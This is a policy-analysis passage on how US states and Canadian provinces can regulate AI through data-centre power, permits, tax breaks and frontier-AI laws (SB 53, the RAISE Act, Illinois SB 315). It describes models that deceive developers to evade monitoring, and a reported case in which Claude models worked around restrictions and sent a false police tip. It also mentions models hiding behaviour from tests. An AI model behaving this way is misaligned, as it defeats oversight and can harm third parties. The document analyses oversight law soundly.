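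In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data-centre connections in Texas until officials had audited every project in the queue. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) puts total connection requests at 474 gigawatts, about nine-tenths of it for data centres. That total is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Officials expected to finish the audit by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Meanwhile, the state's Public Utility Commission adopted weaker connection rules than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

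The audit also collects information about who owns each project, as Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* explains. A state could start with that information to find out which AI developers are expanding within its borders.

Two Canadian provinces choose which companies get electricity. In Quebec, where the government owns the main utility, any new request for five megawatts or more has needed a minister's approval since 2023. The minister weighs the effect on the grid against economic, social and environmental benefits. In November 2023, the government divided 956 megawatts among 11 projects, mostly in batteries and cleaner industry, after receiving requests for more than 30,000 megawatts.

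British Columbia allocates electricity to data centres through a competition. Under a 2025 law, it set aside 300 megawatts for AI and 100 for other data centres over two years, and it opened the first round in January 2026. Bidders compete on price and on benefits to the province, such as keeping data under Canadian control. The AI share could power about 200,000 H100 chips, twice as many as xAI's Colossus had in 2024, so winning could matter to a frontier developer. The province could give extra points to companies that let outsiders test their models.

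British Columbia has also refused power to one kind of computing by suspending new electricity connections for cryptocurrency mines. Conifex, a timber company that wanted to build some, argued that the suspension unfairly discriminated between customers, but the province's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

Control over the grid has less effect on a company that generates its own electricity. West Virginia now lets data centres build their own power plants and run them on any fuel, according to Pluribus News' *States compete for AI-fueled data center boom*.

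### Tax breaks

Many states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Route Fifty's *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states* (2026) reports that Virginia's exemption costs the state about $1.6 billion a year. The projected cost of Texas's exemption is approaching $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). In many states a company gets the exemption almost automatically once its building qualifies (Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax Losses*).

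Lawmakers sometimes ask for more in return. A Colorado bill offered an exemption only to developers that invested at least $250 million, obtained an energy-efficiency certificate and managed their water use, according to Westword.

A state gets much more bargaining power from a tax break than from buying software. Texas's sales tax is 6.25 percent, so an exemption saves a developer $1.25 billion on $20 billion of servers. Buying every state employee an AI subscription would cost California $180 million a year, and the developer would have to provide a service in return.

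### Moratoria and a right to compute

Local governments have moved faster than states to stop data-centre construction. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) counted 222 communities in 30 states with moratoria by April, though some were for solar farms, wind turbines or batteries. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD. On 3 November voters in ten states voted against the industry on all but one of 41 local data-centre measures (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

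Statewide pauses are rarer. Lawmakers in at least 15 states have introduced bills to impose them, but Maine's governor vetoed the one passed there because it didn't exempt a project already under development (Washington Examiner, *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*). Pennsylvania instead requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026).

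Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, by contrast, requires government restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. That is close to the strictest test courts use for limits on speech. The Act counts stopping nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, so a town can still address their noise. It also requires a risk-management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure. A Montana town that wanted to limit the size of training runs would have to prove that no milder restriction would work. The legislature has more freedom because it can amend the Act.

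### Could a permit require AI safety?

A site permit has an advantage over most other state powers because it can cover a model that a company uses internally and doesn't sell. The company still needs a data centre to run the model. If the data centre is in the state, the state has a chance to set conditions before the computing starts, and inspectors would have a site to visit.

A town probably couldn't make approval of a data centre depend on whether a model deceives its developer, because the town's zoning power comes from the state and covers the use of land. The Supreme Court rejected an unrelated permit condition in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). California had told a couple they could rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land, and the Court found no real connection between that demand and the harm the permit was meant to prevent.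 *Nollan* concerns demands for property, so it wouldn't directly bar a requirement to file a safety plan, but state courts apply their own versions of the same idea to zoning.

A state legislature has broader power. It could require anyone who trains a frontier model at a large site to get an independent audit first. This rule would regulate AI development, even though it is tied to a site. The proposed FRONTIER Act would override it as an audit requirement, and the White House's exception for zoning wouldn't clearly protect it.

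Two cases about nuclear power show how much a state's reasons could matter if Congress takes over AI safety. Federal law leaves radiation safety to federal regulators. In 1976 California banned new reactors until the country had a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because the state's purpose was economic, since unsolved waste could make reactors expensive to run. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled against Vermont's attempt to close an ageing plant because it concluded that the state's legislators had really been worried about radiation. By the same logic, New York could keep its pause on data centres if the purpose was to protect electricity customers, but a pause meant to prevent loss of control over AI might be struck down. Legislators who care about both would need to be careful about what they said in debate.

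Tax breaks are the easiest benefit to attach safety conditions to, because a company can turn the tax break down. A state could offer a sales-tax exemption only if every tenant running frontier models at the site has outside audits and keeps logs that its AI agents can't edit. But the state would have less freedom than it has as a buyer, because in *New Energy Co. v. Limbach* (1988) the US Supreme Court treated an Ohio tax credit as an act of government, not participation in the market. The condition would also have to bind the tenants, because the landlord often signs the tax agreement but doesn't control what the tenants' models do.

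A condition on the building itself would be easier to defend. Texas law already imposes disclosure and curtailment duties on sites that use 75 megawatts or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, so that the grid operator can cut their demand in an emergency. Data centres usually switch to their own generators when they lose grid power, so a state could also require equipment that shuts down the chips. This would help if a model got out of control inside one building, but it would not stop copies elsewhere. Somebody would also have to notice the problem and be willing to turn off billions of dollars' worth of machines.

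### Delay and relocation

McGuireWoods reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in data-centre projects. The figure is probably out of date, since it matches a 2025 count by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition. That count classed $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed, which suggests that delay is the more common result.

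Some blocked projects move elsewhere. In 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site nearby. Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex land for Project Blue, a large data centre, and the developer went ahead under the surrounding county's jurisdiction with a design that used less water. When Singapore stopped approving data centres from 2019 to 2022, developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor.

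Data centres also appear to respond to taxes more than most businesses do. The economist Timothy Bartik estimated that typical incentives change between 2 and 25 percent of companies' decisions about where to invest. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by data centres receiving the state's tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. That figure is also an estimate, because auditors can't observe what companies would have done. If it is even roughly right, a safety condition that cost developers more than the exemption was worth would drive most of this investment to states like Kansas, which offers a 20-year exemption for investments of $250 million.

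A pause can still slow a developer if power is scarce everywhere. Suppose a company plans ten equal sites and one state delays its site for a year. The company then has 10 percent less computing than it planned. If its total capacity doubles every year, it is about eight weeks behind schedule (log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 years). It could use those weeks for safety tests or cut its safety tests to make up the time, and the zoning decision doesn't affect which it does. Rivals with no sites in that state are not delayed.

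Coordination among states would reduce relocation within the country, but they compete for the same investment. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction nationwide until federal law protects the public from AI's dangers. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections (Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*), making it harder for developers to avoid the halt by building abroad.

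## Rules aimed directly at frontier developers

A data-centre permit covers one building, and a developer can put its next building in another state. California, New York and Illinois also have laws that apply directly to the developers of the most powerful models, wherever their servers are. These laws give states more oversight of developers' internal work than any other state power, because they make companies report on models they haven't released. They are also the most vulnerable to being overridden by Congress, because the FRONTIER Act would override most of their provisions.

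California's approach is meant to cope with the shortage of evidence about new AI risks, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the state's law into practice (Ziosi et al., 2026). The state lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices, but makes them publish those practices and report on risks. It can use what it learns to write better rules later. Bommasani and colleagues had outlined this approach in their 2025 report for the governor.

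### Three similar laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, with changes that brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

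New York and Illinois copied California's main definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one, so the laws apply before release. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

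All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

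Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), and a person dies or is injured;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

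| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
| Published safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | The same, but "in detail" | The same, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened |
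| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None in the Act | For safety staff |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
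| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version of New York's law dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines. The version legislators passed in 2025 had allowed fines of $10 million, and $30 million for repeated violations.

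The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may take serious concerns to the attorney general or federal officials, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. If a Californian employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. An engineer with no safety duties must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

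A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a frontier model without meeting the revenue threshold for a large developer, because investors' money isn't revenue. It would have to report critical incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework, and all three laws reserve their main civil penalties for large developers.

### Models used only inside the company

The three laws treat internal deployment in nearly the same words. A large developer's framework must describe how it:

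- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally";
- protects the weights of unreleased models from outsiders and its own staff;
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state's office must agree to a different schedule. Illinois's wording leaves it unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule or only to later updates. All three states keep the summaries confidential. The developer must report incidents even if the model was never released, and the reporting forms in all three states must ask whether the incident involved internal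 use.

The laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new frontier model, which they define as making the model available to somebody outside the company. A model that only employees use needs no such report, however powerful it is. The state receives a summary of the developer's risk assessment, but a developer that hasn't done an assessment has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaking its own framework. None of the laws limits what an internal model may do or lets an official inspect its logs.

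New York's law also has a geographical gap, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Crowell & Moring reads the three laws more broadly, as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. That reading is plausible for a public chatbot, but less so for an unreleased model that engineers in San Francisco run on servers in Texas, unless a colleague in the New York office uses it too.

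### Who checks the developers

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is allowed to see all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including documents the developer has redacted for the public, but the developer can require that it be read on the premises without taking notes.

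The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate. A developer that promised to test for deception once a year, and did so, could pass the audit even if it had trained ten new models between tests. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. That could reveal that the rest of the company ignores its safety team.

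The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same copy to the state. The law doesn't require the developer to routinely hand over the unredacted report. But Illinois's public records rules mention unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" state officials, so legislators evidently thought the state might sometimes get one, perhaps during an investigation.

California passed two laws on independent checks of AI in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations to review AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity. An auditor might confirm that a developer filed all its reports on time, while a verification organization could test whether the developer's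 model hides its mistakes.

Neither system is running yet. Executive Order N-9-26, which the State of California published on 18 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to post the criteria for verification organizations. A second deadline, 1 December 2027, appears to be for the register of auditors. In the order, the governor also asked whether California should require large developers to have verification organizations in their laboratories, which suggests that they don't have to use one now. The governor's descriptions of SB 813 don't mention the legal defence that the 2025 version offered. Without that defence, a developer would need another reason to volunteer, such as a lower insurance premium or a state contract.

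### Would the October 2026 incidents have required a report?

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the impact minimal in its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

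Only California's law was in force at the time, but the three definitions are so similar that the answer would probably be the same under all of them. Nobody stole a model's weights, nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing close to a catastrophe happened, so the only remaining possibility is deception of the developer.

Working around a restriction could count as subverting a developer's controls, but the model must also have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer, and the false tip was aimed at the police. The exception for tests may not help Anthropic, since it covers only tests designed to provoke this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's best argument would be that the behaviour must show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and a tip that ended up in a spam folder hardly shows that by itself. One could answer that a pattern of models working around restrictions is the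 kind of evidence the law was meant to collect, but the developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour shows enough risk.

Anthropic doesn't publish how much computing it used to train its Haiku models, which are its smaller ones. If training Haiku 4.5 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the laws don't treat it as a frontier model, and nothing it did, including the false tip, could be a critical safety incident. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it.

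| | Was the law in force in July 2026? | Would it have required a report? | Who would have received one? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| New York | No | Probably not | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | No | Probably not | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |

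Even if the laws had covered the false tip, the deadlines would have started only once Anthropic knew enough about it, so shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped until someone at the company noticed. None of the laws would have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police unless it found an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Suppose the police had believed the tip and injured an innocent man while arresting him. If Haiku 4.5 counted as a frontier model, the same act might have become a reportable loss of control, because somebody was hurt. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to give early warning, because whether the act must be reported depends on how the police respond, even though the model's behaviour is equally informative either way.

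California could still have learned about the incidents in at least two other ways, both of which depend on what Anthropic chose to write. Anthropic might have described them in a quarterly summary if its own assessment linked them to catastrophic risk. If Anthropic promised in its published framework to monitor internal agents and failed to do so, the attorney general could seek a penalty.

### What California may do next

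Before Anthropic's October report, Governor Newsom evidently already thought the reporting rule was too narrow. In his September order, he asked for advice on expanding the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order's preamble mentions AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He also asked for advice on independent checks of developers' safety documents and on a frontier-model "kill switch" that a verification organization would test regularly.

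The Government Operations Agency answered with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor released on 18 November. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political philosopher Rob Reich. The governor's summary calls for state safety standards for all AI companies, not only the largest, and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposes letting officials order a developer to shut down a dangerous model immediately in an emergency and letting them cap recursive self-improvement, the two most ambitious powers any state has considered.

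| Measure | Status in California, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published frameworks, incident reports and internal-use summaries | In force |
| Certification of verification organizations | Enacted, with criteria due by May 2027 |
| Register of AI auditors | Enacted, apparently due by December 2027 |
| State safety standards for all AI developers | Recommended |
| Mandatory independent testing at every stage | Recommended |
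| Reports on a wider range of incidents | Recommended |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Recommended |
| Caps on recursive self-improvement | Recommended |

The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using powers he already has.

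States have long been able to act in an emergency before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city destroy food it considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A shutdown law could work the same way, with a court reviewing the order within days. But the state has to learn of the emergency in time. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, unless the developer sees an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A shutdown power would therefore need a much shorter reporting deadline.

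Turning off a model can also do harm. If hospitals use it to check prescriptions, a sudden shutdown could injure patients. An official would have more reason to hesitate before stopping a public model than one that only the developer's engineers use. The law could let the official start with a narrower step, such as cutting an agent's internet access or taking away its permission to change code.

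A cap on recursive self-improvement would be harder to write. The governor's summary describes self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If the law used that definition, a company might avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each of the model's proposals without reading them. California's privacy rules deal with a similar problem with a test of whether the human reviewer understands the output and can change the result. A cap could use the same test, or it could limit how much computing AI agents may use for training experiments between human reviews. Officials could check compliance with that limit using the company's computing records.

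Supporters describe the proposal inconsistently. According to Newsroom America, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the governor's office describes a "power to cap" it. A ban would restrict companies as soon as it took effect, whereas a power to cap would have no effect until an official used it, probably against strong opposition from the company involved.

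Either version would regulate conduct, so the FRONTIER Act's preemption of disclosure, audit and reporting rules wouldn't clearly cover it. The White House's proposal to stop states from regulating AI development would cover both versions.

### Who reads the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services deals mostly with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, but it has at least some specialist knowledge of AI because Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works there. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but doesn't let it enter a laboratory or test a model. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. In practice, the office would have to rely on whistleblowers, outside experts and the attorney general for much of that verification.

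New York's office will be part of the department that supervises banks and insurers. That department has required financial companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so its staff are used to working with initial reports written in a hurry. The RAISE Act lets the department charge large developers for the cost of running the office and write rules that require more information from them. California's law has no comparable fee and gives its office much narrower power to make rules. Illinois will also charge fees. Its emergency management agency has useful experience supervising a dangerous technology, because it monitors safety at the state's nuclear plants, but it doesn't have that experience with language models.

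None of the three laws sets a minimum number of staff or requires the offices to hire anyone who has built or tested an AI model. Two or three specialists should be able to read carefully the 40 internal-use summaries that ten large developers would send each state every year. Checking whether the summaries were true would take far more people, and developers can pay those people much more than a state can.

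The states could help each other by sharing reports, but their laws make this harder than it should be. The California and Illinois laws let reports be shared with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but don't mention other states. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities". If a developer reported to New York after 72 hours, New York could warn California 12 days before California's own deadline. It isn't clear that California could share its reports with New York.

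The public will learn less about incidents than officials do, because the states' yearly summaries must be anonymous and combine information from different reports. California must publish these summaries from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, while Illinois must publish its first by January 2029. There are so few large developers that a usefully detailed description could reveal which company was involved, so officials may leave out the most important facts.

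California doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said its framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company wrote itself, especially a vague one. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may help if the state's office rejects vague frameworks.

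### How much a $1 million fine matters

A developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, about what Anthropic was earning in April 2026, takes in $1 million every 17.5 minutes. It would take in $3 million, the maximum fine for repeated violations in New York and Illinois, in 53 minutes. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would need 17.5 hours to take in $1 million, so the fine matters somewhat more to the companies that are probably least dangerous.

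The penalties apply to each violation, so they can add up. A developer that failed to send four quarterly summaries and hid 20 incidents could owe California $24 million. That would be only 0.08 percent of $30 billion, while the 4 percent maximum in Quebec's privacy law would come to $1.2 billion. A state that wanted the fine to influence whether a developer releases a model would need a formula closer to Quebec's.

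Under the current laws, a developer that commits a violation risks more than a fine. The attorney general could demand internal documents during a lawsuit, an injured person could cite the violation as evidence that the developer was careless, and investors could sue over a false safety statement. These threats work best against a company that expects to be caught. Cruise feared losing its permits far more than its fines, and the frontier laws give officials no comparable permit to revoke.

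Registration in New York and Illinois comes closest to licensing. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement currently covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A legislature could later require proof of an audit before the state accepts a statement, which would make registration similar to a licence.

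### Objections to the state laws

Developers complain of duplication. The same incident could require reports to four offices in three states, on two different deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as another unique state standard. The extra work looks small for companies of this size, because a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to all four offices. One careful framework could also satisfy all three laws.

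Each law also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has approved that standard. Illinois requires the federal standard to include outside audits too, and New York still requires copies of the reports. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's approach, or at least to let states go further than any federal minimum. For the states, duplication is probably the bigger waste, because three small offices will each try to recruit the same few experts to read the same documents.

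A more serious criticism is that the laws produce disclosure without enough verification. Becerra has said that companies shouldn't "grade their own safety", and under SB 53 they largely do. A false statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation, and employees may report one, but the two laws that prohibit retaliation protect people who already suspect a problem. If a model has hidden its behaviour from everyone at the company, no employee knows enough to report it. Independent testing is more likely to find such behaviour, though a model that detects the test may still hide it.

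The third objection is that some of these risks involve national security, which states are badly placed to judge. Information about how a model could help build a nuclear weapon may be classified, and few state officials have the clearance to see it. Federal agencies can also compare a developer's claims with intelligence about foreign models. This is a good reason to leave weapons testing to the federal government, but a weaker reason to stop states from collecting incident reports, because the laws let companies redact published documents for national security and let officials pass incident reports to federal agencies. State and local hospitals, police and emergency crews would also have to deal with many of the consequences if a model caused a disaster.

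Shutdown orders are harder to defend against this objection, because California might order a developer to turn off a model that the military was using. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a shutdown law had the same exception, a developer could argue that its contract required it to keep the model running. The legislature could reduce the problem by letting the developer keep serving federal users while shutting the model down for everyone else, if its engineers could separate the two.
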